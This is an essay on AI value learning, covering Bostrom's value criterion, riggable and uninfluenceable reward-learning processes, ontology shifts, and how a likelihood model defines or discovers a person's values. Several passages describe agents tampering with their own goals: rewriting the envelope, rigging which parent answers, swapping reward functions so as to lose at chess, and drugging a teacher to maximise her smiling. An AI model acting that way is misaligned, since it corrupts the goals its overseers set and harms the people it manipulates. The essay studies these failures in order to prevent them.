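The envelope in Alexander's comparison comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's version, the paper inside describes a set of values. The agent can't see it but can make sensible guesses, such as that people are more likely to write about reducing suffering or shareholder profits than about covering every lake with plastic bags. The agent has a reason to find out more, since it can serve almost any values better once it knows them, and a reason to avoid irreversible actions in the meantime. As it learns, it changes its beliefs about what its goal requires, but the goal stays the same.

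Bostrom expresses this by rewriting Dewey's formula. Let w be a possible world, meaning a complete way that things might be. With e for the evidence so far and a for an action, the agent takes

argmax_a Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_U U(w) · P(V(U) | w).

V, the value criterion, turns a utility function U into a claim about U, such as "U is the function described in the envelope". The claim could also be that U describes a particular person's preferences, follows from some ethical theory, or is what the agent's owner would have chosen if she had thought things through. Bostrom needs V because only something that can be true or false can have a probability, and U by itself is a rule for assigning numbers. If the description of each world includes every fact that bears on values, then P(V(U) | w) is always 1 or 0, and all the agent's uncertainty is about which world it is in.

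On this account the designer doesn't have to write a separate human model. The likelihood follows from what the agent knows about the world:

P(e | V(U)) = Σ_w P(e | w) · P(w | V(U)).

Suppose the visitor writes either "tea" or "coffee" on a card and seals it, and the designer tells the agent to bring whatever is on the card. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that she is plain-spoken, meaning that she asks for the drink on her card nine times out of ten, and a 20% chance that she is polite, meaning that she asks for the other drink nine times out of ten. When she says "tea", the probability that tea is on the card is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Then the agent sees two of her old cards, and both times she had asked for the drink that wasn't on the card. This makes it about 95% likely that she is polite, so the probability of tea falls to 0.14 and the agent brings coffee.

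The agent could correct its view of how she talks because the old cards showed it the fact that her words were supposed to reveal. It started with only a rough idea of people's habits and learned the rest as it would learn anything else. Bostrom accordingly doesn't count the forecasts P(w | e, a) as strictly part of the problem of giving an AI values, since an agent that made them badly wouldn't be capable enough to worry about. (He adds that an agent might forecast well enough to be powerful and still misjudge possibilities that matter morally.)

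So if there is a card, the specification problem reappears in the criterion, not the likelihood. A designer who replaces the card with "U is what this woman really wants" has to say what would make that true in each possible world. Even if w includes everything she would ever do in any situation, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this fits every reward function. The designer therefore needs normative assumptions in the criterion, rather than in the likelihood, to decide whether P(V(U) | w) is 1 or 0.

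Even an actual envelope is hard to specify. If the goal refers to whatever is in the envelope, the agent may do best by replacing the paper with one that states an easier goal, such as that every whole number have a larger one. The designer therefore has to refer to the paper as it was at a certain time. If she defines time by a particular clock, the agent could try moving the clock's hands.

### Some candidate criteria

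Bostrom's book discusses several criteria, three of which *Superintelligence 21* lists. All of them pick out a set of values without describing it.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI promote a property F, knowing at first only that F is probably what its programmers mean by "friendliness". The programmers can give it initial hypotheses with high probability, for instance that misleading them is unfriendly, but the AI may later reject these. It also treats the programmers as fallible sources of information, so if one of them makes a typing error while explaining friendliness, the AI should work out what she meant to type.

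Christiano's proposal starts with a large set of measurements of how one person responds to things. The simplest mathematical model that fits all the measurements might be a complete model of her brain. The designer then describes a virtual room containing an unlimited computer, and defines U as the utility function that the modelled person would write down after working there. Nobody could ever run this calculation, but it has a definite answer, and the AI could look for evidence about that answer.

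The third criterion refers to the values of superintelligent AIs that alien civilizations may have built. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) calls it the Hail Mary, after a desperate long pass in American football. He offers it as a fallback because he thinks a better criterion, such as what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly, is far beyond anyone's ability to program.

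In the original version, our AI copies the physical structures that it believes alien AIs build. It can't know these exactly, so it needs a way to judge resemblance. People think a large human being is more like a small one than like a cylinder of the same size and weight, but a crude physical measure might favour the cylinder. In a later version, our AI imagines a message appearing in front of an alien AI, asking what program it would like us to run. This avoids having to judge physical resemblance, but before our AI's model of the universe exists, the designer must specify a detector that will find superintelligent agents in it. The later version also fails if every civilization relies on it, because then there are no independently chosen values for anyone to copy.

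These proposals suggest that a designer can trade one difficulty for another. What aliens want might be comparatively easy to specify, but few people would choose it as a guide to life. What people would want after careful thought is a better guide, but nobody knows how to write it as a program.

In an assistance game, the corresponding fact is the parameter θ, which only the human observes. The rules fix its value before anyone moves, so the machine has a fact to learn about. In a simulation, θ is a number in the computer's memory. With a real person, the designer has to assume that something about her plays the same role, and the rules don't specify what. The office worker who has never tried the curry doesn't know how much she would like it. If θ includes how much she would like it, she doesn't observe θ as the game assumes. If θ is only what she currently believes about her tastes, the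 machine will keep bringing her soup even if she would prefer the curry.

### When there is a fact to learn

Bostrom's formula lets a designer choose a criterion that the agent can tamper with, because w includes the agent's actions and their results. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out what is needed to rule out such tampering. They use "reward function" for a function R that assigns a number to each complete history, which is a utility function in the sense used here.

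A learning process, which they call ρ, is any rule that gives a probability P(R | h) for each reward function R after each complete history h. The definition is deliberately broad and includes rules that nobody would call learning. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation after anything the agent might have done, so it covers what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent can find out more about its environment but can't change which one it is in.

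Armstrong and colleagues then introduce η, an environment-to-reward map, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if some η generates it through

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h).

The evidence changes the agent's beliefs about its environment, and η turns these into beliefs about reward functions. η has the same role as Bostrom's P(V(U) | w), with the added condition that nothing the agent does can affect which reward function is right.

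Their example is a child who asks a parent what career to choose. The candidates are a reward function for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. The banker's is easier to satisfy, so it is worth 10 to the child if it is the right one, while the doctor's is worth only 1. The child can ask one parent, and that parent's answer determines which reward function is right. This rule, ρ, stays the same throughout, and only the child's beliefs about the parents vary.

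| What the child believes | Is there an η? | What happens when the child asks |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Yes | The child finds out which answer they agree on |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | No | The answer depends partly on which parent the child asks |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | The child chooses the answer by choosing the parent |

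If the parents agree, η assigns the banker's reward function to the environment where both say "banker" and the doctor's to the one where both say "doctor", whichever parent the child asks.

Suppose all four pairs are equally likely, and the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker's reward function but can't tell whether the father would have agreed, so two environments remain possible. The child's probability for the banker's function is a weighted average of the probabilities η gives it in those two environments. That average can equal 1 only if both probabilities are 1, so η has to give the banker's function probability 1 in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the same argument shows that η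 has to give the doctor's function probability 1 in that same environment. The two functions can't both have probability 1, so no η generates the rule.

A child who already knows that the parents disagree learns nothing by asking them. The child asks the mother, because bankers get 10 and doctors get 1. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking her under either reward function. The child still asks her, and ends up with 9 rather than 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both functions, because the choice of parent affects each one only through the penalty. The child accepts a lower score under both in order to control which one it has.

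Dewey says in a footnote that an agent can't steer what it learns if its probabilities are coherent. This is right if coherence means that the agent has a single set of probabilities covering environments and reward functions together, and that its actions don't affect which reward function is correct. Such an agent has an η. But it isn't enough for a designer to check only that no action changes the average probability of each reward function. With four equally likely pairs of answers, the child has a one-half chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the rule passes this check even though it has no η.

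Armstrong and colleagues call a process that passes this check unriggable, and they use a chess example to show how such a process can still go wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so it is rewarded for losing. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

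### Facts made to order

Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of environments is large enough, then for any unriggable learning process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and so with the same best behaviour. This counts against the idea that the existence of an η shows that a learning process is tracking something real.

In the example of the child, the new η gives the right reward function for each of the four pairs of answers. If both parents would say "banker", it is one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's. If both would say "doctor", it is the reverse. If they would disagree, it is half of each. Suppose the mother says "banker". The child then averages the function for two parents who say "banker" with the function for parents who disagree, and gets exactly the banker's reward function.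 The other answers work the same way.

The child behaves just as before, and now has an η. But nobody thinks that two parents who recommend banking have revealed that their child ought to be one and a half times a banker and minus half a doctor. The chess player's process is also unriggable, so by the theorem an agent that loses on purpose has an η too. If an η exists, the mathematics of learning applies, but a designer who wants the agent to learn about something in particular has to check what the η refers to.

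Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to give any learning process an η. The designer chooses a default policy and defines the right reward function in each environment as the one the process would have arrived at if the agent had followed that policy. The agent cannot change what would have happened. In their own envelope example, an agent has to maximize the reward function written in an envelope. If somebody wrote it an hour ago, the agent has a fact to learn. If the instruction refers to what will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function. If it refers to what would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but that message is no evidence about which reward function it has to maximize.

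They tested the method on a small grid. The agent starts in the square between a pile of money (worth 10 to a banker) and a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). The father is one step away and the mother is two, and each step costs 0.1. When all four pairs of answers were equally likely, an agent that followed the original rule asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2 on average, but its true average was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent with the new η.

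That true average depends on the researchers' choice of default policy. They chose to walk straight to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. If they had chosen to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct, and the same two agents would have earned 5.2 and 2.25. The method usefully ensures that there is a fact about which answer is correct and that the agent can't tamper with it, but nothing about the parents or the grid shows that the mother is the one to believe. A designer who already knows that the mother is the better judge can use the method to specify that.

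### The wrong fact

The designer writes η and can easily write a bad one. Suppose she tells the drinks agent that the right utility function is the one for tea if the visitor arrives in a blue coat and the one for coffee otherwise. The agent can't affect the coat's colour. It can learn the colour quickly and with near certainty, and its probabilities will be coherent, but it will bring the wrong drink about half the time.

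Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar mathematical safety conditions, makes a more worrying version of this point against Armstrong and colleagues. In his example, one reward function measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles over the whole history. The learning process is unriggable because it assumes that the agent can't influence the probability of ending up with this function. But if the agent ends up with it, or expects to, it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

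This example doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern only how the agent learns its reward function. Uninfluenceability stops the agent from manipulating the teacher to change what it learns about its goal, but allows it to manipulate her in pursuit of the goal it has learned. The term misleadingly suggests that the agent will leave people alone. Holtman thinks further conditions would have to separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. That might protect her from the syringe, but a designer would then need to specify which parts of the world make up a state of mind, and would still have to choose a reward function worth learning.

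The condition also makes mistakes in η harder to fix. Armstrong and colleagues observe that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who insists on an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance. They add that she may have to work out how to connect symbols to things in the world, since a process that learns by asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent".

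### Diamonds and John Smith

These definitions have to work inside the agent's model of the world, and that model will change as the agent learns. Soares describes programmers who train an agent to produce diamond. They think of the world as made of atoms, so they label examples by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the agent's model. Then the agent discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no carbon.

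The agent may still prefer some plans to others, but only because of a theory it considers very unlikely. Suppose it gives nuclear physics a probability of 0.999 and the old atomic theory 0.001. Every plan scores zero under nuclear physics, because the tool never finds any diamond, so only differences under the atomic theory affect the agent's choice. It would turn down a plan that makes a tonne of diamond if nuclear physics is true, in favour of one that makes a single gram if the atomic theory is true.

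Any chemist could tell the agent that the programmers meant nuclei with six protons when they said "carbon". Soares suggests that the agent might find this out the way it improved its physics. It would keep the original examples, work out what the programmers had been labelling, and repeat this whenever it found a better model. He considers this promising but not yet close to a formal method. One difficulty is that people rarely think about the world at the level of atoms, so the agent needs models that describe things at several levels and a way to tell which level a label belongs to.

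Hibbard had proposed something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions*. A designer can't refer directly to objects in a model that the agent hasn't built yet, so she writes specifications that the agent later matches to objects in its model. For example, a utility function might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and the specification of John Smith could include his name, address, photographs and recordings of him. Hibbard leaves the matching method to other research. If nothing in the model matches, the agent either fails or keeps exploring to look for a match.

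He tests the idea on a world with three hidden switches, two of which the agent can observe. The agent scores 1 whenever its action agrees with the third. Its designer specifies this switch only as the one the agent doesn't observe, before the agent knows how many switches there are. The agent watches the other two go through a repeating pattern, infers that there must be a third, and works out how it behaves. The agent could feed itself false observations, but it chooses not to. The pattern breaks at random about once in a hundred steps, so an agent that stopped watching would soon lose track of the third switch and start to guess wrong.

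The agent cares about something it never sees, so it wants to see everything else accurately. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs, who are out of sight in the kitchen while he writes. But he points out that the utility function refers to the switch in the agent's model, not to the switch in the world. With three switches and plenty of data, the two are practically the same. In the case of John Smith, the agent might match the specification to his medical record, which contains his name, address and photograph and is easier to observe than his liver. An agent that made this mistake would look after the record, and observing the record more accurately wouldn't correct the mistake.

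### Ghosts

People's models of the world matter as well as the agent's. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's values also refer to things inside their own models. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see, rather than about the light that reaches their eyes. Wentworth calls these inferred things latent variables. For example, he would like people he will never meet to actually be happy, not just to seem happy to him.

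A person acts on her estimate of how things are, so the likelihood has to relate her behaviour to the utility she expects, which may be far from the utility she gets. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in a distant country, but it hardly shows up in the pictures, so he ranks that world as high as the others. In another, he notices a mass grave in a news photograph and ranks that world low. The AI could conclude that he wants genocides to stay out of the news. To avoid that conclusion, it has to treat his rankings as evidence of a concern for the victims, even though neither he nor the pictures can fully show the victims to the AI.

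Wentworth then asks what an AI should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. This person wants more than to believe that the ghosts are happy, so reassurance isn't enough, but there are no ghosts to make happy. If the AI uses the person's model of the world, it will make false predictions. If it uses a better model, the person's utility function has nothing to apply to. Wentworth writes that asking whether such values are "actually being satisfied" is a "type error", a programming term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing.

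He doesn't think all values are like this. Trees form a pattern that even an alien with a very different model could recognize, because examining one tree helps predict what the next will be like. A person who wants more trees is therefore referring to something the AI can find. The same goes for diamonds, and presumably for John Smith. If most of what people care about is like trees, the view that evidence reveals a true utility function can survive a good deal of scientific progress, and the ghosts are a minor exception.

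Many cases fall between trees and ghosts. In 1863 the mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Suppose somebody had earlier trained an agent to produce jade, using only examples of nephrite. The agent then discovers jadeite, which looks similar and which many people admire just as much. It could analyse both minerals completely and still not know whether jadeite counts as jade. People kept using the word for both, but they could have reserved it for nephrite, and that hardly seems a mistake about the stones. Happiness, freedom and friendship may turn out to be more like jade than like diamond. If so, an agent that understood them far better than we do could still face questions about them that no evidence had answered, because nobody had yet decided the answers.

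## The true utility function as something the procedure defines

The question of whether jadeite counted as jade had no answer until people settled on one. Armstrong suspects that many questions about a person's values are like this, and that designers who speak of a true utility function usually assume, without giving a reason, that such questions already have answers. On this view, a designer who chooses a likelihood partly decides what the person's values are.

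### A teapot and a football match

Armstrong's *Learning values, or defining them?* starts with two questions: whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Nobody can answer the first with certainty, because even a complete search a century from now would miss a teapot that had since fallen into the Sun. Yet we feel that the question has a definite answer, almost certainly "no", because someone could have sent a probe to any particular spot and looked.

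In the match, Diego Maradona scored with his hand. The referee allowed the goal, and Argentina went on to win the tournament. These facts are well known, so there is nothing left to investigate. Whether Argentina properly won the match depends on whether winning means getting the official result or outscoring the other side within the rules. Armstrong doesn't think even a god could tell us which meaning is correct.

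A commenter pointed out that if there is a teapot on the International Space Station, the answer to the teapot question depends on whether the station is on the night side of the Earth. So even this question needs a definition of "between the orbits", but once that is defined, the answer is a fact about the world.

Researchers tend to describe value learning as using a procedure P to find a true reward function R that the human already has. Armstrong replies that they have usually supplied only P, and that anyone who thinks R exists independently of P has to argue for it. He would rather they asked, "is P a good definition of human values?"

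The agent runs P either way, but designers who believe in R are less likely to suspect that P will mislead them. When they find a flaw, they try to make P converge better on R, which is hard when nobody has defined R. Designers who see P as a definition look for loopholes in it. If the official result defines victory, for example, a team can win by breaking the rules where the referee can't see, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the definition is for. Armstrong says this way of thinking helped him find some of the problems with value-learning algorithms. He still needs to say what makes a definition good if there is no R for it to match.

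### The smoker

Suppose a smoker tells an agent that he wants to quit, then buys cigarettes on the way home. He has read the health warnings and believes them. The agent has two candidate utility functions, one that values his quitting and one that values his smoking, each with a prior of 1/2. One designer assumes that people mean what they say about smoking, and that craving makes nine in ten of them buy cigarettes regardless of whether they want to quit. Another assumes that people's purchases show what they want, and that nine in ten say they want to quit because others expect them to say so.

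| Designer's assumption | Chance he says he wants to quit | Chance he buys | Posterior for quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words show what he wants | 0.9 if he wants to quit, 0.1 if he wants to smoke | 0.9 either way | 0.9 |
| Purchases show what he wants | 0.9 either way | 0.1 if he wants to quit, 0.9 if he wants to smoke | 0.1 |

The first agent helps the smoker quit, and the second keeps the house stocked with cigarettes. A survey of smokers may not settle which agent is right. The first designer expects 90% of smokers to say they want to quit and 90% to buy cigarettes if all of them want to quit, and the second designer expects the same figures if all of them want to smoke.

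If there is a fact about what the smoker wants, at least one of these agents is wrong about him, even if nobody can tell which. On Armstrong's view, the designers have used two definitions of "what he wants", and each agent has applied its own correctly. The designers should therefore discuss which definition is fit for an agent that will look after him. There are good objections to both, and anyone can raise them without knowing what he really wants. If purchases define what he wants, a tobacco company can make its cigarettes more valuable to him by making them more addictive, and if statements define it, his family can change his values by shaming him into a promise.

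It doesn't follow that any definition will do. The agent that brought coffee to a plain-spoken tea drinker was wrong on either view. What she says, what she drinks and what she is pleased to receive all indicate that she prefers tea, and nobody would seriously propose a definition that ignores all of them. Most football matches have an undisputed winner for the same reason. The smoker is a hard case because signs of preference that usually agree now conflict.

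The agent also still has something to learn. Once the designer has fixed P so that the agent can't influence it, there is a fact about what P would output given complete information about this man. P then serves as the map η, and an agent that has seen too little of him can be wrong about that output.

### Partial preferences

In his later research agenda, Armstrong tries to write a good P. He explains the agenda in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He starts from what he calls partial preferences. For example, someone who is thinking of going to the cinema imagines the evening with and without a friend, and prefers going with the friend. Her mental model contains the film, herself and the friend, and nearly everything else in the universe could be different without affecting the comparison.

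Armstrong treats comparisons like this as the building blocks of her values. He needs an assumption of this kind because he and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. He chose mental models because when people knowingly lie about what they want, what they say differs from the model in their heads.

The agent first has to find these models, which Armstrong regards as a largely empirical task. If a researcher thinks that a pattern of brain activity stands for hunger, but it appears only when the person is having sex, the researcher has misread it. The agent then extends each narrow comparison to new cases, for example by deciding whether a friend who is present only in virtual reality counts as company. It rescales each preference so that the best possible outcome gets 1 and the average outcome gets 0, multiplies it by a weight for how strongly the person feels,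 and adds up the results. Preferences about what kind of person to be seem more fragile, so Armstrong combines them in a way that keeps any one of them from losing too much. The person's preferences about her own preferences, or meta-preferences, can change the weights.

Suppose the smoker has only two possible futures, smoking and quitting. His liking for cigarettes gives 1 to smoking and −1 to quitting, and his concern for his health does the reverse. If the liking has a weight of 3 and the concern a weight of 2, smoking totals 1 and quitting −1. But he also wishes that he didn't like cigarettes. If this meta-preference halves the weight of the liking, smoking totals −0.5 and quitting 0.5, so the agent helps him quit. If it reduces the weight only to 2.5, the agent buys the cigarettes.

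Brain scans might show how strongly the smoker holds each of these preferences, but they can't show how far a meta-preference should lower a weight. The designer has to decide that, at least where the smoker has no view of his own. Armstrong accepts this. He wants an adequate result, not an ideal one, and he includes default rules so that the process always reaches an answer. He expects reasonable variations in the rules to give different but acceptable results, and if a small change led to disaster, he would take that as a sign that the whole approach had failed. A follow-up post, *Full toy model for preference learning*, applies the method to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and the exercise suggested a cleaner way to combine them.

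It is hard to say what would show that one way of combining preferences is better than another. People who improve game-playing programs can count wins, but Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that his project has "no ideal outcome to compare with", so he can't use more data to work out which rules to use. He judges results informally, by people's current preferences.

That standard does exclude some procedures. Armstrong describes a man who keeps making himself more compassionate. He comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes humans because they damage mountains. Each step satisfies the man who takes it, but the man at the start would be horrified. However, Armstrong also expects people to reject nearly any utility function that a computer presents as their own, simply because a computer produced it. He has found no way to accommodate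 this reluctance. If the standard is people's current preferences, and they prefer not to have a machine work out their values, every result of his procedure falls short of that standard.

### Charity and rationality

Philosophers had asked a similar question about ordinary beliefs and desires. In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how each particle in him would move in other circumstances. Lewis then turns to the facts about what Karl believes and wants, and asks, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He isn't asking how anyone would find them out.

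He proposes six principles, of which two matter most here. Under the Principle of Charity, we should interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, with allowances for his evidence and upbringing. Under the Rationalization Principle, we should give him beliefs and desires that make what he does the option with the highest expected utility. The second principle by itself would permit Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy reading, in which a man wants, at every moment, to do exactly what he is doing. Charity counts against that reading, because it is hard to see how anyone could arrive at such desires from values at all like ours.

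For Lewis, these principles in effect both constitute Karl's desires and let us discover them. He thinks that our common-sense theory of persons defines what a desire is, so something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits the principles. Given that definition, facts about Karl determine what he wants. The theory also includes the empirical claim that nearly every human being has a system that fits. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that the best scheme of interpretation is "ipso facto correct", so no further fact could make it wrong.

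For Lewis, the best scheme is the one that works best for Karl's whole kind. He draws an analogy with a faulty pocket calculator. One of its internal states can still count as storing a certain number, even if the fault keeps the state from doing its usual job, because the state stores that number in other calculators of the same model. This somewhat supports using one model of humans for everybody, as designers usually do, although Lewis allows that people may differ too much for it to work.

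This restricts designers more than the football match suggests. Lewis thinks the principles are platitudes that everyone shares, and that anyone who brings in specialist science instead is changing the subject. If a designer's likelihood has people asking for the opposite of what they want for no reason, she is talking about something other than wanting, rather than defining wanting in an unusual way.

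But the platitudes don't settle the smoker's case, because his purchases make most sense if he wants to smoke and his words make most sense if he wants to quit. Lewis mentions a similar case, a compulsive thief with confused desires, where no interpretation fits every principle and different compromises give different answers. He holds that a person's desires are indeterminate where the best interpretations conflict. Neither of the two agents would then be simply right about the smoker, though an agent could still act on what those interpretations agree on, such as that he doesn't want lung cancer.

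Lewis doesn't believe that two very different interpretations could both fit all the principles perfectly. He writes that if somebody proved they could, it would show that we hadn't yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo, and his only argument for it is the lack of convincing examples.

Charity also brings in the interpreter's own values. Lewis anticipates the objection that what Karl ought to desire is only our opinion, and asks, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair reply from someone trying to understand Karl, but it is less reassuring when the interpreter is a powerful agent, because designers who dislike smoking would build an agent that tends to conclude that smokers want to quit.

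### Wanting and liking

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) looks to psychology for a definition of values. He objects that the economist's idea of preference treats a person as a black box. In one experiment, children pointed to either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the tray with five. An agent that inferred their preferences from these choices would conclude they wanted fewer treats.

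Sotala borrows reinforcement learning's distinction between reward, which a learner receives now, and its value function, which estimates how much reward it can expect from a given situation. He suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards. The good or bad feeling that comes with a concept would then encode part of the brain's value function. This could explain why someone who is afraid of snakes may come to dread the zoo, and later any occasion when a friend might suggest going there. A value learner would map a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes.

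The brain has separate processes for wanting and liking, and a person can want something without liking it. Sotala focuses on liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion than a value. On his definition, a smoker who craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them doesn't value them. A smoker who enjoys them but hates the thought of being a smoker has conflicting values, and Sotala admits that his framework doesn't fully explain such conflicts. Neuroscientists might be able to tell which kind of smoker someone is. But Sotala's decision to count liking is a normative assumption, much like Armstrong's choice of mental models. It rests on an intuition about which values matter, and he presents it as a preliminary conjecture.

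Sotala also doubts that every conflict has one correct resolution. When someone thinks through a moral dilemma, the intuitions that lose may become weaker, which could affect how she resolves the next one. Her final values may then depend on the order in which she considers the dilemmas. He suggests that an AI might nudge her towards whichever set of values is easiest to satisfy, if her present values approve of the nudging. That condition is essential, because without it the AI would be choosing her values for its own convenience.

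### More than one utility function

So far the smoker's true utility function has been hard to define, or partly indeterminate. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that there may be no such function. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Under a utility function, any two outcomes are equally good or one is better. If Berlin is right that some outcomes can't be compared in this way, the function an assistance game tries to find doesn't exist. The machine can be uncertain which utility function a person has, but it can't represent the possibility that she has none. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly objects that utility functions leave out values that may be incommensurable.

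Suppose a woman can't decide between a job abroad and staying near her elderly father. The employer offers another €100 a year, and she still can't decide. If the two options had been equal for her, the extra money would have made her choose the job. A utility function can't represent her indecision as a tie, because it must give the job a higher number with the extra money than without it, and those two numbers can't both equal the number for staying.

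This doesn't prove that her options are incomparable, since one may be better for her without her knowing it. Spizzirri rejects that explanation and says there is no correct weighting for her to discover. He supports this by appealing to Berlin's authority and the difficulty of the cases, but someone who thinks hard choices have unknown answers can also accept that the cases are difficult.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keep the assistance game but give the human several utility functions at once. In the simplest version there are two, ν₁ and ν₂. When they disagree about two options, the human can't compare them. If somebody makes her choose anyway, she goes by

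w · ν₁ + (1 − w) · ν₂

where the weight w varies a little from one occasion to the next.

Let ν₁ be the smoker's enjoyment and ν₂ his health, and suppose that smoking beats quitting by 1 on enjoyment and loses by 1 on health. He then buys cigarettes whenever w is above 0.5. If w follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05, he buys them on about 84% of days. A machine that assumes a single utility function will infer that he prefers smoking and makes a mistake about one day in six. Yet he is consistent in one respect, because he always chooses an option that is better for both his enjoyment and his health.

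Benavoli and colleagues show why this matters in an assistance game where the machine can act at once, do nothing or leave the decision to the human. If the machine is certain about the human's utility function but thinks she makes mistakes, it never leaves a decision to her. A rational person can therefore lose control just because a questionnaire made her choose between incomparable options. If she can say that she can't compare them, and the machine keeps her utility functions separate, leaving the decision to her is never worse in every respect than the machine's other actions. They conclude that RLHF is flawed from the start, because it forces such choices on people.

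The machine still needs a likelihood, which must now describe how a person with two utility functions answers questions and makes forced choices. Each candidate in its pool is now a pair of functions, and a designer can still ask what would make one pair the true one.

Keeping the functions separate also doesn't settle what the machine should do when they conflict. Spizzirri objects that the machine must eventually do one thing, so it has to apply some hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. Benavoli and colleagues expect it to ask more often. Asking suits the woman with the job offer, who can make her own decision, but it does less for the smoker, who already decides for himself every day and says he wants help because of what he keeps deciding.

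### Replies

Armstrong agrees that human preferences are far from being a utility function, but he would still build one. In the interview he imagines someone who trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, and would then trade maple pie for the mousse. People usually notice the circle and stop, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. He wants a utility function to protect people's preferences from this kind of drift. He adds that a utility function can represent almost any pattern of preferences. For someone who only wants to obey certain rules, it can assign 1 to obedience and 0 to any violation. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is an adequate utility function, but it doesn't show that the function described the person before it was built, and Armstrong doesn't claim that it did.

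A moral realist, who believes that moral facts don't depend on what anybody thinks, can reject the comparison with football. On this view, there is a right answer about how an agent should treat the smoker, and perhaps about how much equality is worth a given loss of liberty, whether or not anyone could work it out. Spizzirri concedes that building an aligned AI would then mean estimating values instead of specifying them, but adds that realists disagree about what the facts are and haven't explained how we would know we had found them. Armstrong likewise argues in *Learning values, or defining them?* that even if a true R exists, focusing on it is misleading until someone has defined it satisfactorily.

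That argument is a little hasty, because people had been improving thermometers for about two centuries before Kelvin proposed an absolute definition of temperature in 1848. But different thermometers gave similar readings, which was a good reason to think they were measuring something. Moral theories agree less closely, especially about the strange situations a powerful agent might create.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that people construct moral truths through a rational procedure. A designer who agreed with her could encode that procedure without specifying its results, as Armstrong does with his. The procedure would then have an authority that Armstrong's default rules lack. Spizzirri replies that philosophers who take this approach disagree about the procedure's results, and that no data on human behaviour could settle which of them is right.

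Armstrong thinks realists and anti-realists differ mainly in emphasis, at least at first. In his research agenda, he observes that realists often have examples in mind of what would show that realism doesn't work, and that anti-realists still want to simplify and organize their moral intuitions. They could therefore begin with much the same procedure, but they would disagree if it produced a surprise. Suppose both approve a procedure in advance, its result is that the smoker really wants to keep smoking, and the smoker says this is wrong. If the procedure discovers his values, his protest is one more piece of evidence, which the agent may have good reason to discount, but if the procedure defines them, his protest is a reason to look for a different definition.

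## How an error in the likelihood changes the learned utility

Designers will get some details of human behaviour wrong, whether they think a likelihood discovers a person's values or helps to define them. A likelihood is therefore easier to write than a utility function only if a roughly right likelihood gives a roughly right utility function. Whether it does depends on the kind of mistake.

### Size and sign

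Suppose someone picks snack A over snack B 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the utility gap, so

U(A) − U(B) = ln(0.73/0.27) / β.

The logarithm is about 1. A designer who sets β = 1 therefore infers a gap of 1, and a designer who sets β = 0.5 infers a gap of 2. They disagree about the size of the preference, but any positive β implies that A is the better snack. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that the learned reward equals the true reward times the person's actual β, divided by the assumed β. If the true gap is 2 and her actual β is 0.5, a machine that assumes β = 1 learns a gap of 1.

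Suppose she picks A because she thinks it contains chocolate, but it contains raisins, which she dislikes, so B is better for her by 1. The machine observes the same 73% and still infers that A is better by 1. The designer can't fix this by adjusting β, and setting β = 0.5 would double the inferred preference for the wrong snack.

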